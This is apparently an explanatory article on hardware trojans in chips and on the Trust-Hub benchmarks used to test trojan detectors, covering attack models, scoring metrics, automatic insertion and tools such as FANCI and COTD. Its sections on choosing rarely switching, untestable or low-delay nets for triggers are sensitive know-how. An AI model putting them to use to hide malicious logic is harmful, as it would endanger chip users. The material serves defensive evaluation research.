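# Hardware trojan benchmarks and the testing of trojan detectors

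## Hardware trojans and why detectors are tested on planted ones

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit, hidden so that normal testing does not reveal it. The change may involve only a few logic gates among hundreds of thousands. It can make a chip leak a cryptographic key, stop working when the attacker chooses, or wear out early. Public discussion of the threat began with the US Department of Defense in 2005, according to *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study of manufactured chips by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. Researchers have since developed many detectors, which are programs and laboratory procedures meant to tell a tampered circuit from a clean one. They test these detectors almost entirely on trojans planted by other researchers.

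A hardware trojan sits inside a chip's own circuit, so a chip that carries one can look like every other chip of its type. The press uses the broader term "hardware backdoor", which also covers components that somebody added or swapped after opening a finished device. For example, *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reported that in October 2026 thieves took about $102 million in cryptocurrency through implants in Ledger wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' accounts. The implants were an eSIM and an LTE radio module, according to Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed*. *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (Zetter, 2026) described two wallets from the competitor Trezor in which attackers had replaced the microcontroller with one of their own.

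### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, which states what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may draw. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, a program-like description of the circuit in a language such as Verilog. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them, and removes any logic that has no effect. Other software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. A foundry, which makes chips for other companies, fabricates the chip from the layout, and the chip is then tested and packaged.

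Hardly any company does all of this alone. Most chip design companies own no factory and rely on foundries abroad, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, published by the US standards institute NIST. Design companies also buy ready-made blocks, such as a memory controller or an encryption unit, because designing every part themselves would cost too much. These blocks may arrive as RTL, as a netlist or as a finished layout.

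Each handover gives somebody the chance to insert a trojan. At the specification stage, someone who helps set the requirements could write a weakness into the document, which would be hard to detect because every later check compares the chip with that document. At the RTL stage, the vendor of a purchased block could hide a few lines in it, or an employee of the design house could add them to the company's own code. Software tools produce the netlist and the layout, so a compromised tool could alter them without touching the RTL. The foundry receives the complete layout and could add gates in its empty spaces or change the masks that carry the pattern onto the silicon.

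In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) reduce these possibilities to three parties: the vendor of outside blocks, the developer who assembles the chip, and the foundry. Each is either trusted or untrusted, so seven combinations include at least one untrusted party. They call these attack models and label them A to G.

| Model | Untrusted party | Typical situation |
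|---|---|---|
| A | Block vendor | A developer buys blocks from outside |
| B | Foundry | A design house sends its layout to an outside factory |
| C | Developer | A rogue employee or a compromised design tool |
| D | All three | A customer buys finished chips off the shelf |
| E | Block vendor and developer | Only the manufacturing is under trusted control |
| F | Block vendor and foundry | A trusted design house depends on outside blocks and an outside factory |
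| G | Developer and foundry | A company owns its blocks but hires others to design and make the chip |

Some parties pose a greater threat than others. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of trojan insertion from 0 to 10, with 10 for a designer, integrator and manufacturer working together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores are the white paper's own ranking rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A designer knows the inside of the circuit and can choose a trigger that almost never occurs, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to notice. Rekhi and colleagues also treat the testing stage as critical, even though nobody can insert a trojan there, because a corrupt tester could approve chips that contain trojans.

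Other lists are longer. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* distinguishes seven attack scenarios, including attacks during testing and distribution. On August 25, 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, released best practices for ASICs (chips made for one particular application) with a threat catalog of 18 categories of compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The catalog covers the stages from design requirements to delivery and user documentation, according to *Beyond Trusted*, a post by the chip company Rambus on Design & Reuse. For testing detectors, the three-party scheme is usually enough, because it determines whether a defender has code, a netlist, or only a finished chip.

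### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. EthernetMAC10GE-T710, a test circuit that Shakya and colleagues describe, shows both on a small scale. Its host circuit, the ordinary circuit into which they planted the trojan, is a controller for a fast Ethernet connection.

The trigger is a comparator that checks 16 signals against a fixed 16-bit pattern. Its output changes from 0 to 1 only when all 16 match at the same moment. That output feeds the payload, which sits on a single internal wire of the controller. While the output is 0, the wire carries its proper signal and the chip meets its specification. When the output is 1, the payload overrides the wire's signal, and every gate that depends on the wire receives the attacker's value instead.

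Shakya and colleagues give the trojan's probability of activation as 6.4 × 10⁻²³. A tester who applied a billion random patterns per second would wait around half a million years for it to fire. If each of the sixteen signals were 0 or 1 with even odds, the required pattern would come up about once in 65,536 tries, and an ordinary simulation would soon hit it. The stated probability is far lower, which implies that the odds are far from even. The signals come from rare nets, which are wires whose value seldom changes or seldom takes one of its two values. If the signals are independent of each other, each takes its required value only about 4% of the time on average, since 0.041¹⁶ is roughly the stated probability.

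The chip security researcher Krieg explained in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023) that trigger conditions are usually values or sequences that the attacker controls, or events that occur predictably at some point in the system's life. The attacker therefore does not have to wait for the trigger to occur by chance, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search the whole space of inputs for it.

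Payloads differ more than triggers do. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts them by effect into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. A common payload for leaking information is a multiplexer, a switch with two inputs and one output. It passes on the ordinary output signal until the trigger fires, then passes on secret data instead. Some trojans have no trigger and start working as soon as the chip has power. Others, called parametric trojans, add no logic but alter a physical property such as the width of a wire. Most detectors are trained and compared on functional trojans, which add or change logic.

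A trojan that rarely activates is hard to find by testing, but its trigger requires certain structural features. A comparator has to combine many wires into one, and its output has to reach an important part of the circuit. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) identifies two traits, many inputs and a path to the chip's outputs, that let an analysis of the gates pick out suspect parts of a circuit without activating the trojan.

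### Ways of looking, and the golden model

Broadly, there are four ways to search.

- Reading the design: a program, or a mathematical proof procedure, examines the RTL or the netlist for logic that seldom acts or that serves no stated purpose.
- Running tests: engineers apply input patterns, often ones chosen to stir up rare nets, and compare the outputs with the correct ones.
- Measuring power or delay: instruments record the small extra current or the lost time that additional gates cause, even while the trojan is asleep.
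- Imaging the finished chip: a laboratory opens the chip, photographs its layers under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the layout, a method with which Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 planted changes.

Several of these methods compare the chip or design under test with a golden model, a version of the design known to be free of trojans. Whether one exists depends on the attack model. A design house that distrusts only its foundry can use its own layout file, as Puschner and colleagues do, on the assumption that every step before manufacturing was clean. A developer who buys a block from a vendor has no such reference, because the only version of the block is the one under suspicion. Shakya and colleagues note that most measurement techniques, if not all, require a golden model. Even with a golden model, no two chips from the same production line are identical,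 and at small feature sizes the natural variation in power and speed can hide a trojan or make a clean chip appear to contain one.

For purchased blocks, the defender must therefore rely mostly on reading the design. But many vendors deliver their blocks encrypted or as finished layouts, which the buyer can use but not inspect.

### Why researchers plant the trojans themselves

Researchers would ideally test detectors on real trojans, but there are hardly any. Krieg wrote in 2023 that no real hardware trojan attack had come to light, so everything in the field rested on assumptions about what attackers might do. Researchers have reported a few backdoors in commercial chips, but far too few to test a detector on. Specialists in network attacks, by contrast, can use records of real intrusions.

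The makers of ordinary chip tests do not face this difficulty either, because they look for manufacturing defects, such as broken wires. As Shakya and colleagues put it, "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot." Defects follow physical regularities that engineers can model, whereas a trojan depends on the purpose of whoever designed it.

So researchers plant trojans, and for years each team planted its own. Shakya and colleagues object to these "home-grown" trojans. A trojan built to demonstrate one detection method may suit that method and be a poor test of others, and nobody had checked that the trojans met the minimum requirement of evading routine factory tests. Teams also assumed different circuit sizes, amounts of manufacturing variation and levels of trigger difficulty. Some reported a detection percentage, while others reported error rates or test coverage. Suppose one team finds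 95% of its trojans by measuring power and another finds 80% of its own by reading netlists. We cannot tell from these figures which detector is better, because the first team may have planted larger trojans.

The remedy was a shared set of trust benchmarks. A trust benchmark is a known circuit with a trojan planted in it, along with documentation of where the trojan is, what triggers it and what it does. The main collection, Trust-Hub, held 91 benchmarks when Shakya and colleagues described it in 2017 and 106 by Krieg's count in 2023. By then it had long been the de facto standard. Developers can download the circuits, run their detector on them and check the results against the documentation.

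Publishing a shared collection of worked attacks also teaches attackers, a problem Krieg raises about the whole field. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, add that the public circuits are hand-made and much smaller than industrial chips, and that releasing truly malicious RTL carries ethical and operational risks. The public trojans are therefore likely to be tamer than those an attacker would build in private, at least in scale.

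### How to count hits and false alarms

When we know which gates belong to trojans, we can score a detector by counting its right and wrong classifications. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 Trust-Hub netlists containing 49,124 gates, of which 340 (0.69%) belong to trojans. A hypothetical detector that examines each of these gates might produce the following counts.

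| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan gates | 306 | 34 | 340 |
| Clean gates | 488 | 48,296 | 48,784 |
| Total | 794 | 48,330 | 49,124 |

Recall is the share of trojan gates that the detector flags, here 306 of 340, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean gates that it wrongly flags, here 488 of 48,784, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan, here 306 of 794, or 39%. About three in five alarms are therefore false, despite the high recall and low false positive rate. Clean gates outnumber trojan gates by more than 140 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces more alarms than the trojans do.

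Accuracy, the share of all gates that the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because a detector that flagged no gates would score 99.3%.

F1 joins precision and recall in one number. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 0.54, whereas the ordinary average of the two would be 0.64. The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller value, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with high recall. In one test, Xiao and colleagues found that a simple statistical model reached an average recall of 0.94 but an F1 of only 0.29, because it wrongly flagged almost 9% of the clean gates.

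Most detectors give each gate a suspicion score, and recall, false positive rate, precision and F1 all depend on the threshold above which a gate is flagged. Average precision needs no threshold. It is calculated by ranking all gates from most to least suspicious, taking the precision of the list down to each trojan gate, and averaging those values. If a circuit has three trojan gates and they rank first, second and fifth, the values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of gates that are trojan gates, which is 0.007 for the 16 netlists.

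Such figures also depend on whether a study counts gates, as above, or whole circuits. If a detector flags one gate of a ten-gate trojan, a study that counts circuits records a success, while one that counts gates records a recall of 10%. Recall figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

None of these scores can be computed without the answer key. Recall requires the true number of trojans, which nobody knows for a block that a company has just bought. A benchmark therefore serves as a kind of calibration. Testers measure how often the detector misses planted trojans and use that rate to estimate how often it misses unknown ones. The estimate holds only as far as the planted trojans are about as hard to find as the unknown ones, and only if the clean parts of the benchmark set off false alarms about as often as real designs do. Attackers have a strong incentive to break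 the first condition by making their trojans harder to find than the planted ones.

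## How the Trust-Hub circuits were built and rated for difficulty

How hard the planted trojans are to find depends on which wires Trust-Hub's makers chose for the triggers to monitor, which factory tests they required the trojans to pass undetected, and how they scored difficulty.

### Two grants and a website

The US National Science Foundation paid for the start of Trust-Hub through two awards to the University of Connecticut, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The first was a $40,000 planning grant that ran from June 2010 to May 2012. One graduate student and one undergraduate used it to develop a preliminary set of benchmarks and the website. The main grant of $447,693 ran from March 2011 to February 2015. Its aims included a large set of trust benchmarks, an analysis of each one's complexity, and procedures for generating new ones automatically. In their closing report,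 the researchers counted more than 100 benchmarks and three hardware platforms for validating them.

Salmani, Tehranipoor and Karri described the method for netlists in a 2013 conference paper, *On Design Vulnerability Analysis and Trust Benchmarks Development*. In 2017, Shakya and colleagues extended it to RTL code and finished layouts. Their paper is the fullest account of how the circuits were developed.

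### What the suite holds

The host circuits are a mix of working designs and old academic test circuits. The table groups the 106 entries that Krieg listed in 2023.

| Host circuit | What it is | RTL | Netlist | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encryption unit | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| RS232 | Serial port | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| MC8051, PIC16F84 | Small microcontrollers | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| EthernetMAC10GE | Network controller | 0 | 4 | 6 |
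| BasicRSA | Encryption unit | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| s15850, s35932, s38417, s38584 | Test circuits from 1989 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| b15, b19 | Test circuits from 1999 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| wb_conmax, vga_lcd, memctrl | Bus switch, display controller, memory controller | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| MultPyramid | Undocumented | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TRIT | Automatically generated circuits | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 59 | 39 | 8 |

AES and RS232 are the host circuits for exactly half of the entries. Because many entries share a host, the benchmark can inflate the score of a detector that was developed using that host.

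The trojans are also concentrated in a few types. Shakya and colleagues sorted 88 of them by the stage at which an attacker would insert them, and put 80 at design, 8 at fabrication and none at specification, testing or packaging. Thirty-five change what the circuit does, 34 deny service, 24 leak information and 3 degrade performance, with some counted under more than one effect. None is in a memory. Krieg knew of no study that had tested a detector on the parametric trojans, which come without trojan-free versions for comparison.

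Each file name gives the host circuit, followed by a T and the numbers of the trojan, its placement and its version. EthernetMAC10GE-T710, the circuit from the previous section, has trojan 7 at placement 1, version 0. MC8051-T1000 is an 8051 microcontroller with trojan 10 at placement 0, version 0. The trojan numbering restarts for each host, so trojan 10 in one circuit may have nothing in common with trojan 10 in another.

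A benchmark's documents describe the trojan, give its size and, for netlists and layouts, give the probability that its trigger fires. Some benchmarks include a golden model. Most have two test benches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit. One runs the clean version and the other sets off the trojan. Shakya and colleagues ask researchers to look up the trojan's location only after running their detector, because knowing it could bias the detector's design. Nothing enforces this request, and anyone who develops a detector on the suite for several months will learn where the trojans are.

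Some of the packages were incomplete. Slayback (2015), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote extra files for the thesis *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*. Two of these files are libraries of circuit modules needed to synthesize RS232-T1000 to RS232-T2000.

The files in a benchmark's package determine which attack models it suits. EthernetMAC10GE-T200, for instance, includes a golden netlist and a layout containing a trojan, but no RTL code or golden layout. Without RTL code, it cannot represent a purchased block of RTL code that contains a trojan. A researcher could use it to represent an untrusted foundry, but would first have to generate a clean layout from the golden netlist.

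### Why the counts differ

Shakya and colleagues gave the total number of Trust-Hub circuits as 91 in 2017, although the entries in their detailed list add up to 88. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020), *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) and *Trojan Playground* (2023) all gave 96. Krieg gave 106 later in 2023.

Most of the rise seems to reflect real additions. Seven of Krieg's entries belong to hosts that the 2017 list does not name: four on b15, one on the memory controller and two for TRIT, an insertion tool. Existing hosts also gained variants. Damljanovic, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark Suite of RT-level Hardware Trojans for Pipelined Microprocessor Cores*, counted 52 RTL benchmarks. Two years later, Krieg counted 59. Krieg lists six more for AES and four more for RS232, but classifies three b19 circuits as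 netlists where the 2021 count had them as RTL, which accounts for the whole difference of seven.

The total of 106 is a count of catalog entries, and the number of separate circuit files is higher because some entries contain several. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* drew 30 netlists from 19 packages, because each of its eleven RS232 packages holds one version for a 90-nanometer manufacturing process and another for 180 nanometers. The two TRIT entries contain even more netlists. *R-HTDetector* (2022) used 15 from just one TRIT collection, built on five host circuits that appear nowhere else in the suite.

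Krieg's figure appears to be the latest full count. The collection remains in use. The University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection & Prevention* page still directs researchers to Trust-Hub for benchmarks and insertion tools, and Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments on its netlists in 2026. In 2021 Damljanovic and colleagues announced 28 trojans for a 32-bit processor with a four-stage pipeline and said they would upload them to Trust-Hub, but the trojans had not appeared in Krieg's list. They objected that the only processors in the suite were small and outdated, such as the 8-bit 8051, and that detectors tested on them had never been tried on anything as complex as a modern chip. None of the eight basic trojans in their set increases the processor's area by more than 0.1%.

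### Searching a netlist for hiding places

Before planting a trojan, Shakya and colleagues search the host circuit for wires, or nets, whose use in a trigger would barely affect the chip's power consumption or speed and would escape routine factory tests. The search has three parts, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of nets. They demonstrate it on the Ethernet controller, which has 102,047 components joined by 102,669 nets.

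The analysis starts with power. A gate draws a small burst of current whenever its output changes, so a trojan whose inputs seldom change draws little. For every net, the analysis calculates a transition probability, the chance that the net changes value. It assumes that each circuit input and memory cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and calculates the probabilities through the circuit from there. An AND gate that combines ten such signals outputs 1 only once in 1,024 times on average, and nets that follow several such gates hardly ever change. In the Ethernet controller, the number of nets with a transition probability below a given limit drops quickly as the limit is lowered.

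| Transition probability | Nets | Share of all nets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 23,783 | 23.2% |
| Below 0.01 | 7,003 | 6.8% |
| Below 0.001 | 367 | 0.36% |
| Below 0.0001 | 99 | 0.10% |

The second part concerns delay. Connecting a trojan to a wire adds capacitance, the electrical load a gate must charge before the signal can change, and this slows every path that runs through the wire. The slowest path in a chip limits its clock speed, and testers measure the slow paths closely. A fast path has time to spare, so a little extra delay goes unnoticed. Shakya and colleagues add up the capacitance along each path as a stand-in for its delay. The largest total in the controller is 0.06572 picofarads. They assume that testers can check any path above 70% of that value, which leaves 14,927 paths below the limit. They also avoid choosing two wires on the same path, because the delays would add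 up.

The third part is structural. Factory tests check for defects by seeing whether a change on a wire shows up where the tester can read it. No test can do this for some wires, because redundant logic masks the signal or keeps the tester from controlling it. Such a wire would be an excellent place to attach a trigger, but the Ethernet controller has no wires of this kind.

The search then keeps nets with low transition probabilities that are either untestable or on separate fast paths. Since the controller has no untestable nets, all 494 of its candidates come from the second group. They make up about 0.5% of the circuit. Shakya and colleagues do not give the transition limit they used, but it must have been above 0.001, because only 367 nets fall below that value. Many of the candidates therefore switch more often than the 99 quietest nets.

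Other host circuits differ widely in how well they can hide a trojan. The test circuit b19 has 70,259 nets, of which 4,530 have a transition probability below 0.0001, and eight faults that no test can reveal. In s35932, none of the 6,269 nets has a transition probability below 0.1. A trojan there has to take its trigger signals from nets that switch fairly often, so its trigger can be rare only if it requires many of those signals to have particular values at the same time. A detector that looks for connections to rarely switching nets therefore faces a different task in the two circuits, even if the trojans have the same design.

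Once they know the rare nets, Shakya and colleagues pick a few at random, build a trigger from them, and use a commercial test generator to confirm that some input pattern can activate it. This check is needed because two rare values may be incompatible. For example, one wire might be 1 only when the other is 0. A person then inserts the trojan and connects its payload. They explain that finding a trigger is easy to automate, but in 2017 they still considered choosing a payload for an arbitrary circuit an open problem.

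A foundry that adds a trojan to a layout also needs room for the extra gates. Shakya and colleagues divide the layout of b15 into squares and measure the empty area and the free wiring channels in each. They then look for squares with room that also contain rarely switching nets on fast paths, because they think a careful attacker would also want the trojan to be hard to detect.

### Rating lines of RTL code

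RTL code has no gates or wires to measure yet, so Shakya and colleagues rate how seldom a line of code executes. Conditions such as IF statements decide which lines run, and each condition restricts the values of a control signal. They define statement hardness as

hardness = ((U − L + 1) / (U₀ − L₀ + 1))⁻¹

where L₀ and U₀ are the lowest and highest values that the signal can take according to its declaration, and L and U are the lowest and highest values for which the line executes. The fraction inside the brackets is the share of values that let the line run, and the hardness is its inverse.

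Suppose an 8-bit counter can take any value from 0 to 255. An outer condition requires a value below 64, and an inner condition requires a value from 0 to 3. A line inside both conditions runs for 4 of the 256 values, so its hardness is 256/4, or 64. A line with no condition has a hardness of 1. If a 32-bit signal must equal one particular number, the hardness is about 4.3 billion.

A second measure, observability, describes how easily a signal reaches the circuit's outputs. An attacker would favor code that seldom runs and whose effects are hard to see from outside. Shakya and colleagues compare two small test designs, b01 and b05, and conclude that b05 is more vulnerable. The highest hardness in b01 is 64, with an observability of at most 0.5, whereas b05 contains a statement with a hardness of 440,000 and an observability of 0.

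Statement hardness is quick to compute, but it treats every value in the declared range as equally likely. A real control signal may stay at 0 nearly all the time, or may pass through every value in turn. The counter above would reach the "hard" line four times in each full cycle, so a 256-tick simulation would run it. The measure is therefore better for suggesting where an attacker could hide a trojan than for estimating how long a tester would need to find it.

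### Checking the trojans against factory tests

Shakya and colleagues built the Trojan Evaluation Suite, a chain of mostly commercial design programs, to make sure that routine production tests do not trigger their trojans.

The suite first synthesizes the circuit and generates the test patterns that a factory would use to find manufacturing defects. Stuck-at patterns test for wires that are permanently 0 or 1, transition-delay patterns for wires that change too slowly, and path-delay patterns for whole paths that are too slow. The suite then applies the patterns to a simulation of the circuit with the trojan inserted. It records each change on each wire, including those inside the trojan, and reports whether the payload ever acted.

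The worked example uses a 12-gate comparator trojan, triggered by one 16-bit pattern, in the Ethernet controller. Shakya and colleagues applied 5,218 random input vectors and counted 106,664,486 signal changes in the circuit, of which only 4,229 were inside the trojan. On average, a gate in the controller switched about once every five vectors and a gate in the trojan about once every fifteen. The payload never activated, but the trojan still drew some power.

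This demonstration used random inputs instead of the production patterns the suite is meant for, and such a trigger would almost certainly stay inactive through 5,218 random vectors. The suite also tests only one of the two things a good specimen needs, which is that ordinary tests don't activate the trojan. It doesn't test whether the trojan, once activated, would do harm in a manufactured chip, and Krieg later found that many of the benchmarks fail on that and related points.

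### The detectability score

For trojans in netlists, Shakya and colleagues also calculate a score called detectability. It combines the trojan's two physical traces, extra switching and extra capacitance, in a vector with two parts:

t = ( (A_trojan / S_trojan) / (A_free / S_free), C_added / C_path )

A_trojan is the number of value changes inside the trojan during a simulation with random inputs, and S_trojan is the number of gates in it. A_free and S_free are the same quantities for the clean circuit. The first part is therefore the average activity of a trojan gate relative to that of a gate in the clean circuit. C_added is the capacitance the trojan adds, and C_path is the original capacitance of the most heavily loaded path it touches. Detectability is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts.

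The comparator trojan illustrates the calculation. Shakya and colleagues placed it at four locations in the Ethernet controller, and called the first TjG-Loc1. There the trojan's 12 gates changed value 10,682 times, or 890.2 times per gate. The controller's 102,047 gates averaged 1,045.2 changes each. The first part is 890.2 / 1,045.2 = 0.8516. The trojan adds 0.00029 picofarads to a path of 0.04136, so the second part is 0.0070. The length of the vector is

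√(0.8516² + 0.0070²) = 0.8517,

which matches the published value of 0.85166. Almost all of it comes from switching.

A higher score means that a trojan is easier to detect, because more switching and more capacitance leave larger traces and raise the score. Shakya and colleagues write at one point that the score "represents the difficulty of detecting a Trojan", which suggests the opposite, but their discussion of the results is consistent with the formula. They call TjG-Loc4, which has the highest score of the four at 1.079, the easiest to find, and TjG-Loc3, at 0.304, the hardest. The score of the same 12-gate circuit thus differs more than threefold depending on where the circuit is placed.

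The published scores contain a more serious inconsistency. Scores for the four locations in the Ethernet controller equal the length of the vector, as the definition requires, but in a second set of results, for ten trojans in other hosts, most scores equal the sum of the two parts. For s38417-T200, the parts are 0.237 and 0.174. The published score is their sum, 0.411, while the length of the vector is 0.294. The table gives nine of the fourteen scores recomputed from the published counts and capacitances.

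| Trojan | Switching part | Capacitance part | Length | Sum | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TjG-Loc1 | 0.852 | 0.007 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.852 |
| TjG-Loc2 | 0.337 | 0.069 | 0.344 | 0.406 | 0.344 |
| TjG-Loc3 | 0.287 | 0.101 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.304 |
| TjG-Loc4 | 1.075 | 0.094 | 1.079 | 1.169 | 1.079 |
| s38417-T200 | 0.237 | 0.174 | 0.294 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| s38584-T100 | 1.196 | 0.063 | 1.198 | 1.259 | 1.259 |
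| s35932-T200 | 0.938 | 0.325 | 0.993 | 1.263 | 1.263 |
| s35932-T300 | 0.315 | 0.061 | 0.321 | 0.376 | 0.375 |
| s35932-T100 | 0.362 | 0.070 | 0.369 | 0.433 | 0.866 |

Six of the ten trojans in the second set have published scores that match only the sum. Three have scores that match either calculation, because one of the two parts is zero or nearly zero. The score for the last, s35932-T100, is about twice the sum and matches neither calculation. Small differences in the third decimal place come from rounding in the published capacitances.

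The choice of formula changes the ranking of some trojans. s35932-T200 is slightly easier to detect than s38584-T100 by the sum, but clearly harder by the length. The order of s38417-T200 and s35932-T300 also reverses. Anyone comparing the Ethernet trojans with the others should therefore recompute all the scores with the same formula. The overall ranking changes little, however, because scores differ much more between trojans than between formulas. In the host circuit s38584 alone, the published scores run from 0.014 to 2.846. The lowest belongs to a trojan of 83 gates that never switched during the simulation, and the highest to one of 731 gates that adds nearly three times the original capacitance of the path it touches.

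Even when the score is calculated consistently, its first part does not grow with the size of the trojan, because it is an average per gate. At TjG-Loc1 the trojan's gates were 85% as active as the host's, yet they produced only 0.01% of all the switching in the chip. An instrument that measures the chip's total current would have to detect that 0.01% amid electrical noise and the natural variation between chips.

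The score also leaves out the shape of the logic, which detectors that read the netlist depend on. The quiet 83-gate trojan might be hard to find with a power meter but easy to find in the list of gates. The score applies only to netlists, and more than half of the suite is RTL code. Shakya and colleagues designed the vector so that others could add parts to it, such as one for electromagnetic emissions, but the published scores use only power and delay.

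### Automatic insertion with TRIT

A fixed collection of benchmarks has two weaknesses that better scoring cannot fix. Its users know where each trojan is, and it covers a tiny part of what an attacker could do. In a circuit with just 99 rare nets, there are 1.1 billion ways to choose six of them for a trigger, before anyone picks a payload. Cruz, Huang and colleagues responded in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* (2018) with a tool that generates new benchmarks on demand. The tool, known as TRIT, is available through Trust-Hub.

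The user supplies a netlist and a list of settings, including the number of trojans to insert, the number of wires that feed each trigger, and the threshold below which a wire's value counts as rare. The last two together determine how rarely the trojan fires. The user can also include some wires without rare values in the trigger, and can choose whether the trojan disrupts the circuit or leaks information. The trigger may fire the first time its condition is met or only after the condition has occurred several times. The user can supply a template for designs that these options don't cover.

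TRIT simulates the circuit to find its rare nets, draws random combinations of them as triggers, and rejects any trigger whose wires no input can bring to the required values together. The wire that the payload alters must come later in the circuit than the wires that feed the trigger, because otherwise the trojan's output could loop back into its own input. A change on that wire must also be visible at an output of the circuit. To test this, TRIT treats the wire as stuck at one value and searches for an input that would reveal the fault. If there is none, the trojan could fire without any noticeable effect, so TRIT picks another payload. The hand-built benchmarks had a check on the trigger, but TRIT routinely checks the payload as well.

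Cruz and colleagues report that COTD, an existing detector, performed poorly on circuits from their tool. COTD reads a netlist, rates each wire by how hard it is to set and how hard it is to observe from outside, and then sorts the wires into three groups. It missed none of the trojan signals, but it raised false alarms in every circuit because the payload changes the ratings of the ordinary gates around it, and COTD then flags some of those gates too. An engineer would still have found the trojans but would also have had to inspect clean logic. The experiment is evidence that good results on the fixed suite may not carry over to new trojans.

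Inserting trojans automatically removes one kind of bias but may introduce another. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* points out that TRIT chooses trigger wires only by the probability of their values, while other classes of trojan may depend on other features. An always-on trojan, for example, has no trigger. A detector could do well on any number of TRIT circuits by learning to recognize wires with improbable values.

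Krieg raises a different objection to the TRIT circuits, which he left out of his review. The functions of their host circuits are undocumented, the tool places the triggers at random, and the payloads alter random signals. Krieg assumes that an attacker has a goal, such as obtaining a secret key or controlling a processor, and a random change to an unknown circuit does not serve such a goal. By this standard, hand-built trojans that leak an AES key are better models of an attack, even if there are few of them. TRIT circuits are more useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether a detector can find small, rarely active additions that its developers have never seen.

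TRIT also needs a netlist, so it cannot generate new trojan-infected examples of the RTL code that a buyer of third-party circuit blocks may receive. *DTjRTL* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a configurable tool that inserts trojans into RTL code.

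## How detection tools work and what they scored on the suite

Most published detectors search for logic that is rarely active or for structures that resemble known triggers. Some use hand-written rules, and others learn rules from labeled examples. Many papers report near-perfect scores on Trust-Hub circuits, but they measure different things, and a detector that does well in one paper can do badly in another.

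### FANCI and wires that their inputs barely affect

Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan introduced FANCI in 2013. It analyzes a design's logic and needs neither a golden model nor test patterns. FANCI examines the logic that drives each wire and gives every input of that logic a control value. The control value is the share of cases in which flipping only that input changes the wire's value.

Flipping either input of a two-input XOR gate always changes the output, so both control values are 1. In a two-input AND gate, flipping one input matters only when the other is 1, so the control values are 1/2. In a 16-input AND, a flip matters only when the other fifteen inputs are all 1. Those fifteen inputs have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, and only one of them is all ones:

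control value = 1/2¹⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003

All sixteen inputs have this value. FANCI combines a wire's control values into one score, such as their mean, and lists the wire as suspicious if the score falls below a threshold.

The trigger of EthernetMAC10GE-T710 is such a 16-input AND, with some inputs inverted. Inverting an input does not change how often each input affects the output, so the control values are again 2⁻¹⁵. FANCI weights all input combinations equally, so its scores do not depend on how rare the 16 signals are.

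Ordinary circuits contain wide comparators too. A counter may stop at a fixed 16-bit value, and a memory block may respond to only one address. These comparators probably cause many of FANCI's false alarms. Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra report in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra* that FANCI flags about 1% to 8% of nodes, including some in circuits without a trojan. In the Ethernet controller, that would mean 1,000 to 8,000 suspect nodes for a trojan of perhaps a dozen gates.

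Computing time is another limit. A complete table of cases has 65,536 rows for 16 inputs and more than 4 billion for 32. In *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021), Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues consider FANCI difficult to use on large designs for this reason.

VeriTrust, also from 2013, uses the functional tests that engineers already run on a design. It flags signals that those tests never showed to be necessary for the design's normal function. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) points out that an engineer has to examine by hand what either tool flags. In 2014, a project called DeTrust produced trojans that evaded both tools.

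### COTD and wires that are hard to set or to observe

Salmani's *COTD* uses two measures long familiar to test engineers to find trojans in a netlist without a golden model. Controllability rates how hard each wire is to set, and observability rates how hard it is to observe. For both, a higher number means more difficulty.

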